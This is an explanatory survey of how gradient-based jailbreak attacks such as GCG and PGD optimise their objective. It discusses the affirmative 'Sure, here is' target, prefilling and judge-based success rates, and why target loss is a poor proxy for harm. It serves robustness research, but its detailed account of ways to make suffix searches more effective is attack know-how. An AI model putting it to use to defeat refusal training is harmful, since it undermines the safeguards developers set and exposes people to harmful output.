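# The choice of optimization objective in discrete adversarial attacks on language models

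## What does a discrete adversarial attack on a language model optimise?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers who offer one as an assistant train it to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime, and researchers test that training with adversarial attacks. An adversarial attack is an attempt to find an input that gets the model to give an answer its developers trained it to withhold. People have long done this by hand, with role-play scenarios and invented excuses. Many automated attacks leave the harmful request unchanged and use a computer search to find an adversarial suffix to add to it. The suffix is a string of tokens, the words and word fragments in which a model reads and writes, and is usually gibberish to people. Such attacks are called "discrete" because every token comes from a fixed list, with nothing in between any two entries.

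Most discrete adversarial attacks optimise the likelihood that the model's answer opens with a fixed phrase such as "Sure, here is", called the affirmative target. They don't directly optimise how harmful the answer is. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, noted that virtually all optimisation-based attacks relied on the affirmative target. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) still presents it as the objective of the representative token-level attack. When a developer reports that such an attack rarely succeeds, the result therefore comes from a search for a phrase rather than for a harmful answer.

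### From next-token probabilities to an answer

Given the tokens so far, a language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole answer $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these next-token probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Generating an answer also requires a rule for picking each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token, so a given prompt always yields the same answer. Sampled decoding draws each token at random from the model's distribution, so the same prompt can yield a refusal on one run and compliance on the next. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the likelier tokens.

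### What refusal training changes

Refusal training shifts these probabilities mostly at the start of the answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the chat versions of two open model families, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, with their base models. It measured how far apart the chat and base models' next-token distributions were at each position in harmful answers to 330 test instructions. The gap was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Llama 2's chat version opened its own answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the instructions.

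They also used prefilling, which means writing the first tokens of the model's answer and letting it continue. The base Llama 2 model, which has had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Conversely, as they prefilled the chat models with more tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

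Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to training. Human-written demonstrations almost never show an answer that begins to comply and then stops, so the model gets little practice at recovering. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once nearly all of those open with a refusal, hardly anything later in them is left to penalise. Their measurements are from 2024 and from models with about seven billion parameters, but *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training in the same terms. If that description is right, an attacker who controls the first few tokens of an answer can influence much of what follows.

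### The target loss and teacher forcing

Write $x$ for the request, $s$ for the adversarial suffix and $y^\star$ for the affirmative target, which has $H$ tokens. The target loss is the negative log-likelihood of the target given the attacked prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y^\star \mid x, s) = -\sum_{t=1}^{H} \log p(y^\star_t \mid x, s, y^\star_1, \dots, y^\star_{t-1})$$

The attack searches for the suffix that minimises this loss. A loss of zero would mean that the model is certain to begin its response with the target. The loss does not depend on anything after the $H$-th token.

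The conditioning in the sum deserves a second look. The third term is the probability of the third target token given the first two, whether or not the model would ever have produced those two. This is teacher forcing: each target token gets its score as if all earlier ones had already appeared. Suppose a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.001 as its first token, and then, with "Sure" in place, gives the next three target tokens 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. The product is about 0.0007 and the loss is about 7.3, of which the first token alone contributes 6.9. If a suffix lifts that first probability to 0.6 and leaves the others alone, the loss drops to about 0.9, and greedy decoding now produces the whole target. (These numbers are made up, but a model that nearly always opens with a refusal will look something like this.)

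With teacher forcing, the attacker can compute the loss in one forward pass, because they know the target text in advance and can place it after the prompt. This pass gives the probability of every target token. Scoring an answer the model actually generates takes far more computation. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that an attacker would have to generate the answer a token at a time, pass it to a classifier, and then propagate gradients back through one forward pass per token.

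### Why searching over tokens is harder than searching over pixels

The classic adversarial examples fool image classifiers. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so an attacker can reduce the loss in many small steps, using the gradient of the loss (its rate of change with respect to each input value) to choose each step. A token, however, can only be swapped for a different token, and the gradient describes the loss only near the current one. Trying every possible suffix is infeasible, because a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens gives roughly $10^{96}$ suffixes of length 20.

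Carlini and colleagues tested two leading text attacks of the time on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using cases that brute force had already shown to be solvable. The better attack solved 11.1% of them, and 30.6% when given ten times as many tokens to work with. On Vicuna, a chat model built on Meta's LLaMA, the same two attacks produced short toxic outputs at most 8% of the time. The team then attacked models that accept images as well as text, some of them built on Vicuna. They used the same kind of objective, making a harmful opening likely, but adjusted pixels instead of tokens, and succeeded every time. The comparison is imperfect because an image gives the attacker far more values to adjust and the experimenters set no tight limit on the changes. Still, it suggests that the low success rates for text came from weak search rather than robust models.

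### One step of GCG

A few weeks later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a text search that worked much better. It needs access to the model's weights. A typical run starts from 20 placeholder tokens and repeats the following step 500 times.

1. Write each suffix token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a one at that token's entry and zeros elsewhere. Compute the gradient of the target loss with respect to these vectors. For position $i$ this gives one number $g_i[v]$ per vocabulary token $v$, and swapping the current token $a$ for $b$ should change the loss by roughly $g_i[b] - g_i[a]$.
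2. At every position, shortlist the $k = 256$ tokens with the most negative gradient values.
3. Build 512 candidate suffixes, each of which differs from the current one by a single random swap from the shortlists, and compute the exact target loss of each with a forward pass.
4. Adopt the candidate with the lowest loss.

The estimate in the first step is rough because it assumes that the loss changes linearly when one token is swapped for another. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps, then computes the exact loss to choose among them. The shortlists hold 5,120 possible swaps, and each step tries 512. In the published algorithm, the best candidate replaces the current suffix even if it is slightly worse, so the loss can rise between steps.

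GCG thus uses the objective twice, first to propose swaps and then to choose the best one, and either use can be changed without the other. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the true gradient with a learned prediction that takes less compute, and leaves the exact scoring unchanged. Speed matters because a full run scores 256,000 candidates. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) put the time at 20 minutes per test case for a model with seven billion parameters on one high-end graphics processor.

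GCG can also look for a universal suffix, one that works on many requests, by summing the target losses over a set of requests, and over several models if they share a vocabulary. Zou and colleagues found that suffixes built this way on small open models sometimes also worked on commercial models whose weights they could not access. When they tried several suffixes per request, the attack succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 but only 2.1% to Claude 2.

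### Projected gradient descent

The other way around the problem is to temporarily treat tokens as continuous. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) adapts PGD, the default attack on image classifiers. Each suffix position holds a mixture of tokens, with non-negative weights that sum to one. The attack takes a gradient step on the weights, projects the result back onto the set of valid mixtures, and applies a second projection that concentrates each mixture on a few tokens. It then takes the highest-weighted token at each position, computes the target loss of the resulting string, and keeps the best string found so far. On Vicuna, PGD reached an attack success rate of 87% in 60 seconds per prompt, against 83% for GCG, and overall it matched GCG in as little as a tenth of the computing time. PGD's times are averages over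 25 prompts run in parallel. However, a good mixture may not produce a good string, and the search can run for many iterations without finding a better one.

### Where the affirmative target came from

GCG's search method builds on *HotFlip* (2017), which introduced swaps guided by one-hot gradients to fool text classifiers. The objective there was clear, since the attacker wanted the wrong label. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to text generation in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, where the objective was harder to specify. They wanted GPT-2 to produce racist text of any kind. Nobody can list all such text, so they optimised a stand-in, the likelihood of about thirty statements written by hand.

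The search that Wallace and colleagues used already shortlisted tokens by gradient and then scored them by their actual loss. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used a variant of it to find out what models know. GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in that it considers swaps at all positions in each step, whereas AutoPrompt fixes one position beforehand. This difference had a large effect when Zou and colleagues tried to make Llama 2's chat version output exact harmful strings. GCG succeeded on 57% of the strings and AutoPrompt on 3%.

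*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) strongly influenced the log-likelihood objective. In it, Jones, Dragan and colleagues searched for prompts that a model would complete with a particular output under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, which has no useful gradient, so they maximised the output's log-probability instead. This substitution is sound for an exact string. If the string's total probability is at least 0.5, each token's conditional probability is also at least 0.5, so greedy decoding must produce the string.

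Carlini and colleagues then optimised the same quantity for only a short harmful opening and relied on the model to continue in the same vein, which it did in their experiments. Zou and colleagues replaced the harmful opening with an agreeable one, an idea they took from handwritten jailbreaks that told the model to begin with "Sure". They had considered using a complete harmful answer as the target, but that singles out one answer among many and ties the suffix to one request. Targeting only the first token was too loose, because a suffix could change the subject, for example by asking for a joke, and "Sure" would be a natural reply. They settled on "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request, hoping that a model that began this way would go on to fulfil the request.

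It is easy to see why this caught on. The target takes no effort to write, since one template fits every request. The loss is differentiable and costs one forward pass, and the attacker needs neither sampled answers nor a second model to grade them. What the attacker would really like to minimise is closer to an expression that Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, wrote down:

$$-\log \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}_x} p(y \mid x, s)$$

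Here $\mathcal{Y}_x$ is the set of all harmful answers to the request $x$. It is far too large to enumerate, so the target loss replaces it with the set of all answers that start with the target, some of which are harmless.

### How researchers count a success

The difference between those two sets matters when deciding whether an attack worked. Zou and colleagues released a benchmark, AdvBench, which has two halves. One half contains 500 harmful strings, and an attack succeeds only if the model outputs the exact string, so the loss and the test of success concern the same text. The other half contains 500 harmful behaviours, phrased as instructions, and any reasonable attempt to comply counts as success. Most later work uses the behaviours, which require a person or a program to read the answer and judge whether the attack succeeded.

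Many studies of GCG counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". A stricter method is to use a judge, a model that scores whether the answer is harmful. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, applied both methods to GCG attacks on a small Qwen model. The attack success rate was 93.3% with phrase matching and 62.6% with GPT-4o as the judge. Judges also make mistakes, but a difference that large is reason enough to check how a paper counted successes before comparing its numbers with another paper's.

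HarmBench was an attempt to standardise all this. It has 510 behaviours, 400 of them purely textual, and many later papers use a subset of 200 "standard" ones that resemble AdvBench's. Its attack success rate (ASR) for a behaviour $b$ is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i), b\big)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the attacked prompts, $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer and $c$ is the judge's verdict, one for harmful and zero otherwise. The judge for most behaviours is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. It looks for a clear attempt and not for competence, so malicious code with a bug in it still counts. The answer comes from greedy decoding and runs to 512 tokens, a length that Mazeika and colleagues fixed after finding that, under phrase matching, the number of generated tokens alone could change the ASR by up to 30%. Because the judge sees only that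 one greedy answer, a suffix that draws out harmful text in some sampled answers but not in the greedy one goes down as a failure.

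## Why can a strong search still fail when its loss is a proxy?

A search can bring the target loss close to its minimum and still produce a failed attack. Geisler and colleagues report that GCG found a suffix that made Gemma 1.1 7B more than 60% likely to open with the affirmative target, but the model then completed the answer harmlessly, in an almost mocking tone. Further search would have helped little because the loss was already near its minimum. The attack failed because the loss measured only the likelihood of the affirmative opening, not whether the full answer was harmful.

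### The ideal objective

Let $r(x, y)$ be 1 if the judge counts $y$ as a harmful answer to request $x$, and 0 otherwise. The ideal objective is the total probability of all harmful answers:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, s) = \sum_{y} r(x, y)\, p(y \mid x, s)$$

Maximising this sum is the same as minimising the log expression from Zhu and colleagues in the previous section. If the judge gives graded scores between 0 and 1, the sum is the expected harm, which is the judge's score averaged over the answers the model would give. Geisler and colleagues note that expected harm is still the probability of a harmful answer if the judge is well calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it scores at 0.7 are harmful.

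The sum has far too many terms to compute, so an attacker would have to estimate it by sampling answers and judging them. Zhu and colleagues point out that this makes every evaluation slow. They add that methods for predicting a model's future output from its current state reach only a few tokens ahead, while recognising a harmful answer often takes hundreds. Sampling also works worst at the start of an attack, when harmful answers are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, ten samples will contain no harmful answer about 99% of the time, which gives the search nothing to go on. Taking even ten samples for each of the 256,000 candidates in a GCG run would require 2.56 million answers.

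### What the target loss adds up

The probability of the target opening is also a sum over whole answers:

$$p(y^\star \mid x, s) = \sum_{c} p(y^\star \oplus c \mid x, s)$$

Here $c$ runs over every possible continuation and $\oplus$ joins two texts. Continuations that are refusals or jokes, or that stop right after the opening, count just as much as harmful ones.

Write $p$ for the probability of the target opening, $h$ for the chance of harm after it, and $g$ for the chance of harm after any other opening. Then

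$$P(\text{harm}) = p\,h + (1-p)\,g$$

The target loss, $-\log p$, does not depend on $h$ or $g$. If every suffix had the same $h$ and $g$, with $h > g$, lowering the loss would always raise the chance of harm, which equals $g + p(h - g)$. But a suffix can change all three numbers. For example, one that makes the model more agreeable might also make it treat the request as a joke, which raises $p$ but lowers $h$.

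### Consistent, misspecified and overconstrained objectives

An objective is consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. For the target loss, this would require that whenever $\mathcal{L}(s_1) < \mathcal{L}(s_2)$, suffix $s_1$ also has the higher $P(\text{harm})$. Consistency concerns only how the objective ranks suffixes, so a consistent objective can still be very hard to optimise.

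An attack can fully optimize a misspecified objective and still produce harmless answers. When $p = 1$, the target loss is zero and the chance of harm is $h$, which may be small. Prefilling the target sets $p$ to 1, so it tests this without any search. When Zhu and colleagues prefilled the target, outright refusals disappeared, but many answers were still incomplete or didn't really fulfill the request.

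An overconstrained objective is needlessly hard to meet because it requires wording the model would rarely use. Llama 3, for example, seldom opens with "Sure" but often with "Here". When Zhu and colleagues replaced "Sure, here" with "Here" in the targets and reran GCG, final losses fell and more attacks succeeded. The search no longer had to optimize for a word that did not help the attacker. *NonTextual Target Attack* (2025) also criticizes rigid openings, and adds that a search may fail to reach one even after many iterations.

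An objective can be misspecified without being overconstrained, or the reverse. A complete harmful answer, which Zou and colleagues considered as a target, would not be misspecified, since $h$ would be 1, but it would be severely overconstrained. For a model that readily outputs "Sure", that single word has the opposite problem, because it is easy to reach but guarantees almost nothing. A search with more compute may eventually reach an overconstrained target, but more compute can't fix a misspecified one. The usual target can have both faults. According to *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025), generic affirmative phrases are improbable outputs for a safety-trained model, and a model forced to output one often repeats the phrase and then refuses.

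### Two prompts that the target loss ranks the wrong way round

Suppose an attacker has two candidate prompts for the same request (the numbers are invented).

| | $p$ | $h$ | $g$ | Target loss | $P(\text{harm})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.034 |
| Prompt B | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 3.91 | 0.295 |

For A, the chance of a harmful answer is $0.60 \times 0.05 + 0.40 \times 0.01 = 0.034$. For B, it is $0.02 \times 0.05 + 0.98 \times 0.30 = 0.295$. GCG would keep A and discard B, although B is almost nine times as likely to get a harmful answer. Even if a perfect optimiser raised A's $p$ to 1 and left $h$ unchanged, the chance of a harmful answer would only reach 0.05.

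With the other numbers fixed, the two prompts are equally harmful when $h = 0.5$, and the target loss ranks them correctly when $h$ is higher. So the usual objective works well on a model that nearly always complies after generating "Sure, here is", and it works less well as models more often refuse after that opening.

The Gemma case above resembles Prompt A. The nearest parallel to Prompt B comes from Geisler and colleagues, who observed that some models refuse in their first sentences and then answer anyway. The target loss does not reward such an answer.

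*From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood* (2026) connects the two objectives through a reweighted distribution $\pi$, which multiplies each answer's probability by its harmfulness and then normalises. If the judge's score for an answer does not depend on the suffix, the gradient with respect to the suffix works out as

$$\nabla \log \sum_y r(x,y)\,p(y \mid x, s) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x, s)$$

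The right-hand side is a weighted average of target-likelihood gradients, with every harmful answer serving as a target. The usual attack replaces this average with the gradient for one fixed text. This is a tolerable approximation for Prompt A, because 88% of the weight in $\pi$ (0.030 of 0.034) falls on answers that begin with that text. For Prompt B the share is 0.3%, so the attack would be raising the likelihood of text that very few of the harmful answers, by weight, begin with.

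### The same problem in image classifiers

Researchers attacking image classifiers had problems with their losses years earlier, though at first the difficulty was optimisation. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, examined defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first. It had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but their own attacks succeeded every time.

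"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" compares seven loss functions for attacking image classifiers. Each is designed to reach zero or below exactly when the classifier outputs the class the attacker wants, so the losses share a goal and differ mainly in how easy they are to optimise. The quality of the resulting images still varied by a factor of three. When the attacker aimed for the hardest class for each image, three losses based on output probabilities succeeded on only 17% to 59% of images, depending on the set-up. The best loss, which used logits (the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities), succeeded on all of them.

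Cross-entropy performed worst, although earlier papers had recommended it most. It is the negative log-probability of the target class, so it is the image counterpart of the target loss. The attack minimised the change to the image plus a constant times the loss. The gradient of this loss was about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and about $2^{-1}$ near the closest adversarial image. A constant large enough to move the search away from the original image was therefore about a million times too large later on, and the search then gave almost no weight to keeping the change small. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) also recommends logits, because they vary mostly linearly while a loss can vary exponentially.

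*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and found a related problem in seven. These seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they left the attacker with gradients that were missing, random or too extreme to use. Here too the attacker's goal was sound, but the search could not optimise for it with those gradients. Attacks that approximated or averaged the gradients broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

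In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) distinguished losses that are hard to optimise from losses that are poor proxies for success, a problem they called "an orthogonal and deeper issue". With a poor proxy, even an optimiser that always finds the best value may return an attack that fails. They circumvented thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had already faced attacks designed for them, and listed five as examples of this problem. Their remedy was to require consistent losses.

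One of these defences used a separate detector for each class and predicted the class whose detector gave the highest score. In the original evaluation, the attack tried to maximise the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the true class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 2. Adding 3 to every score raises this objective from 2 to 5 but leaves the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead maximised the gap between the score of one chosen wrong class and the highest score among the other classes, and repeated this for each wrong class. Robust accuracy, the share of images the classifier still got right under attack, fell from 55% to 37%. Some of that drop may come from the repeated runs rather than the new loss.

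In another case, improving the loss made the attack easier to catch. The defence flagged images whose classification reacted unusually to random noise, and one cause of a flag was abnormally high confidence, which standard attacks maximise. Tramèr and colleagues instead tried to match the logits of an ordinary image from a different class. The defence's reported detection rate had been 71.4%, but the simpler version of the detector caught only 17% of these attacks, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise.

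### What carries over to generated text

Geisler and colleagues apply Tramèr's standard to language models and conclude that the affirmative objective is inconsistent. A low attack success rate can therefore come from a weak search or an inconsistent loss as well as from a robust model. Carlini and Wagner's remedy, rewriting the loss in terms of logits, only helps with the search. It might make the target loss easier to minimise, but a suffix that makes the target certain would still minimise it fully, whatever the model says next.

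A consistent loss is much harder to write for text than for a classifier. A classifier's label depends on a few numbers from one forward pass, so an attacker can turn the condition for success almost directly into a loss. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) observes that deciding whether a text answer is objectionable is difficult and often subjective. It therefore defines a jailbreak through a checking function that returns one or zero, such as a search for the target string or a judge's verdict. An objective is then consistent only relative to a particular check. If the check only looks for the target phrase at the start of a sampled answer, the target loss is consistent, because the success probability is $p$. If the check judges the whole answer, the same loss is inconsistent.

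Suffix attacks also lack a sanity check that image attacks have. An image attack with no limit on distortion should always succeed, since the attacker can turn the image into a different one, and Athalye and colleagues treat any success rate below 100% as a sign of a broken attack. A suffix attack has no such guarantee, because the harmful request stays in the prompt and there may be no string that overcomes the refusal. An evaluator can still allow a longer suffix and track both the loss and the success rate. Zhu and colleagues doubled the suffix from 20 to 40 tokens. Longer suffixes generally reached lower losses, but with the usual target the success rate barely changed on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. When a larger distortion budget doesn't make an image attack more successful, Athalye and colleagues take that as evidence that the search is stuck. Here the search was still lowering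 the loss, which suggests that the problem is the loss itself.

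## How often does a likely affirmative opening lead to a harmful answer?

A likely affirmative opening usually doesn't lead to a harmful answer, at least on the 2023 and 2024 chat models that Zhu and colleagues attacked. They ran 800 GCG attacks with the usual target on four models and labelled every answer by hand. Roughly 90% of the attacks failed, and the failure rate stayed above 80% even among those that reached a low target loss.

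### What the failed answers looked like

Zhu and colleagues ran GCG on 50 highly harmful requests from AdvBench, with 1,000 steps per attack. An answer counted as a success only if it complied, was complete, and was faithful to the request, meaning on topic, detailed and realistic. They sorted the failures into three groups. In a direct refusal, the model declines from the start. In an incomplete answer, it gives the affirmative opening and then stops or adds only a disclaimer. An unfaithful answer may be long but is useless to the attacker, for example because the model turns the request into a gardening joke or sets it in a video game.

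The table gives the breakdown for 20-token suffixes, in per cent. These figures come from an automatic judge that agreed with the hand labels 92% of the time on average, and 86% of the time on Gemma 2. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Harmful | Direct refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful | Harmful share of non-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.0 | 72.3 | 0.0 | 14.6 | 47 |
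| Llama 3 8B | 12.8 | 45.6 | 22.1 | 19.5 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 | 48.3 | 16.8 | 18.1 | 32 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.2 | 4.0 | 17.0 | 67.8 | 12 |

The four success rates are close together, but the attacks fail for different reasons. Llama 2 mostly refuses outright. Gemma 2 rarely does, but only about one in eight of its non-refusals is harmful. The last column is only a rough estimate of $h$, the chance of harm after the affirmative opening, because some non-refusals may open in other words. A stronger search can help a lot on Llama 2 by reducing refusals, but Gemma 2 has almost none left to remove. On Llama 2, doubling the suffix to 40 tokens cut direct refusals from 72% to 50% and raised the success rate from 13% to 26%.

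In another experiment, GCG generated the whole 40-token prompt instead of adding a suffix to the request. Direct refusals fell to 3% or less on every model except Llama 3, where they fell to 16%. Success rose to 42% on Llama 2 and 47% on Llama 3.1. On Llama 3 and Gemma 2 it was slightly lower than with a 40-token suffix, at 14% and 7%, because incomplete and unfaithful answers replaced the refusals. Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers trained the newer models to recover after an affirmative opening, perhaps using these same openings, but the developers have not published their training data, so this is a guess.

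A more recent count found a failure rate even higher than 90%. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran GCG on all 520 AdvBench behaviours against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. One of them labelled the 1,040 answers by hand and found 4.2% harmful for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. Their figures imply that only 68 answers contained no refusal phrase, and that 41 of those were harmful. This supports the high failure rate but can't confirm how the failures break down, because a phrase check does not separate an immediate refusal from one that follows an affirmative opening.

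*Sockpuppetting* (2026) reports that published GCG success rates for Llama 2 7B on AdvBench range from 23.7% to 88%, and attributes the spread mainly to randomness in the attack. The papers also differ in how they count a success. A single failure rate therefore depends heavily on the set-up, and the reasons for failure are more informative.

### Prefilling as a test of the target

A GCG run can fail because the search did not make the target opening likely enough, or because the opening did not lead to a harmful answer. Prefilling the response with the target opening separates these two causes, since any remaining failures are due to the target and not the search.

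When Zhu and colleagues prefilled the response with the affirmative opening, the refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than GCG's. An optimiser that always forced the opening but did nothing else would have done no better than prefilling.

The prefilling test measures $h$ for a prompt without an optimised suffix, but a suffix might change what the model does after the opening. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examines more than a thousand GCG suffixes for Gemma 2. Even with the affirmative opening prefilled, many of them had a higher success rate than a suffix of meaningless placeholder tokens. The target loss does not reward this effect, so it is a by-product of the search. Prefilling alone will understate what such a suffix can do, but it is still a useful shortcut, because Zhu and colleagues found that an opening's success rate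 under prefilling correlates with the success rate of GCG attacks aimed at that opening.

### Failures before the opening appears

A suffix can have a low average loss and still fail to make the model produce the first word of the target. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, collected such suffixes for Llama 2 7B and used teacher forcing to record how highly the model ranked each target token. Almost every token ranked at or near the top, except the first, which ranked far lower. When the model generated its own answer, it began with an apology and went on to refuse.

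Liao and Sun call this exposure bias, an older term for the mismatch between predicting the next word of a given text and continuing text the model has generated itself. Zhou, Huang and colleagues call it token shift in *Don't Say No* (2024).

A target can have a low average loss and still be unlikely to appear if most of the loss falls on its first token. Suppose the target has 20 tokens and an average loss of 0.2 per token, which looks low. The total loss is 4, and if the first token accounts for all of it, that token's probability is $e^{-4}$, or about 0.018. Sampled decoding would produce the opening about twice in a hundred tries, and greedy decoding would almost certainly never produce it. Greedy decoding is guaranteed to produce the target if its total probability is above 0.5, which means a total loss below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, or an average below about 0.035 here. Exposure bias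 can therefore explain failures when the loss only looks low, but not when it is practically zero.

An affirmative first token can be very unlikely before optimization begins. Thompson and Sklar (2024) report in *FLRT* that, for one plain harmful request, Llama 3 8B gave "Sure" a probability of $8 \times 10^{-15}$ as its first token and "Here" a probability of $4 \times 10^{-6}$. The corresponding losses are about 32.5 and 12.4.

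The share of failures due to exposure bias is less clear. In a pilot experiment, Zhou and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps and measured the success rates of 50 suffixes from every 25th step. The suffix with the lowest loss was not the most successful, either overall or within the final batch. They attribute this to token shift. But the pilot compared success with overall loss and did not measure the first token's loss separately, so a model that gives the affirmative opening and then doesn't comply could produce the same pattern.

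One remedy is to give the early tokens more weight in the loss. Zhou and colleagues do this in their attack and add a term that penalises refusals. Liao and Sun also weighted the first few tokens more heavily, but many of the failures remained. The search may still have been unable to change the model's first token, or some of these suffixes may have failed for another reason.

### Failures after the opening appears

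In the other kind of failure, the model produces the target but then fails to give a harmful answer. Thompson and Sklar saw this in Llama 2 and in Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, with losses near zero. In their example, the model completes the affirmative sentence, adds that the activity is illegal and declines to continue. Zhou and colleagues give further examples from answers that phrase matching misjudges. One answer repeats the opening sentence over and over, and another agrees to the request but only offers further assistance.

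Thompson and Sklar suggest one way the search itself causes such reversals. The search repeatedly found prompts that state part of the target text. Language models readily repeat text from their prompts, so a suffix containing fragments of the target makes the target more likely. The loss falls, although the model is no more inclined to help. In the notation of the previous section, $p$ rises while $h$ stays low. Llama 2 was particularly prone to reversing after prompts like these. Thompson and Sklar give an example but do not count how often this happens, so its share of all failures is unknown.

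In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers at every step of GCG and had a judge score each one from 0 to 1. The scores clustered into refusals, compliant answers that were incomplete or irrelevant, and harmful answers. As the search went on, refusals became rarer, but the proportion of harmful answers among the non-refusals barely changed. On Llama 3.1 8B, with one answer per prompt, the success rate rose from 22% after 5 steps to 37% after 250.

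This is compatible with the finding that suffixes help even after a prefilled opening, because Beyer and colleagues classify whole answers by their harm score. An answer that opens with "Sure" and then declines may score as a refusal. A suffix that stops the model from declining after such an opening would then reduce the number of refusals without changing how harmful the compliant answers are.

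Beyer and colleagues had expected the affirmative target to be the cause, since it gives no signal once the model complies. However, they saw very similar curves with Geisler and colleagues' attack, which uses a judge's scores in its objective, and they could not explain why. Some of the pattern may therefore come from the models or the search method rather than the target.

### Does a lower loss still predict success?

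The strongest evidence that a likely affirmative opening leads to a harmful answer comes from a different kind of attack. In *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had one language model write readable prompts and ranked them by target loss. A second model then explained why some prompts ranked higher, and a third turned the explanation into instructions for the next round. One target was a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal representations when it begins harmful output. The attack succeeded on 44% of 50 requests, compared with 2% for GCG.

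The loss on this model stayed high, but successful attempts had a lower average loss than failed ones at both the start and the end. The successful answers did not start with the target, and in some the model refused before complying. Presumably a prompt that makes the model more compliant raises the likelihood of many affirmative openings, including the target, so the target's likelihood can indicate compliance even if the model never produces it.

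Some of this difference may come from the requests themselves. If successful attempts already have a lower loss at the start, the model may be less likely to refuse those requests. But when Sabbaghi and colleagues reversed the ranking before showing it to the second model, the success rate dropped. This suggests that the loss also helps identify which of several prompts for the same request is better.

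Liao and Sun's results point the same way, even though they argue that loss is a poor guide for choosing a suffix. On Llama 2, the lowest-loss suffix worked for 6 of 30 requests, while trying every candidate from the search, up to 256,000 per request, worked for 23. For those 23 requests, an average of about 12,300 candidates worked per request, so a random candidate would have worked roughly 5% of the time. The lowest-loss suffix worked for 6 of the 23, or 26%. Choosing by loss was therefore several times better than choosing at random, but it still failed on most of the requests for which some candidate worked. Liao and Sun also note that suffixes with a lower loss have a higher chance of success.

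The findings fit together if the loss is informative over a wide range but poor near its minimum. Since $p = e^{-\mathcal{L}}$, the formula from the previous section becomes

$$P(\text{harm}) = g + e^{-\mathcal{L}}(h - g)$$

If $h = 0.3$ and $g = 0.01$ (invented values), lowering the loss from 8 to 0.5 raises the chance of harm from 1% to 19%, while lowering it from 0.1 to zero adds less than three percentage points. Two suffixes with the same loss can also differ in how often they lead to harm. At a loss of 0.1, a suffix with $h = 0.1$ has about a 9% chance of harm, and one with $h = 0.5$ has about a 45% chance. Sabbaghi and colleagues compared prompts at high losses, whereas Thompson and Sklar's reversals happened at losses near zero.

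This does not fully account for the results of Zhu and colleagues, who found almost no relation between final loss and failure rate. If $h$ were the same for every attack, a lower loss should have brought at least some extra successes. Echoing suffixes could cancel the gain by combining a low loss with a low $h$. Another possible explanation is that the comparison mixes four models. Gemma 2 rarely refused, so its attacks probably reached low losses, but few of its non-refusals were harmful. Many low-loss attacks on Gemma 2 could hide a real relation within each of the other models. This would fit the results for Llama 2, where the success rate doubled with longer suffixes, which generally reached lower losses.

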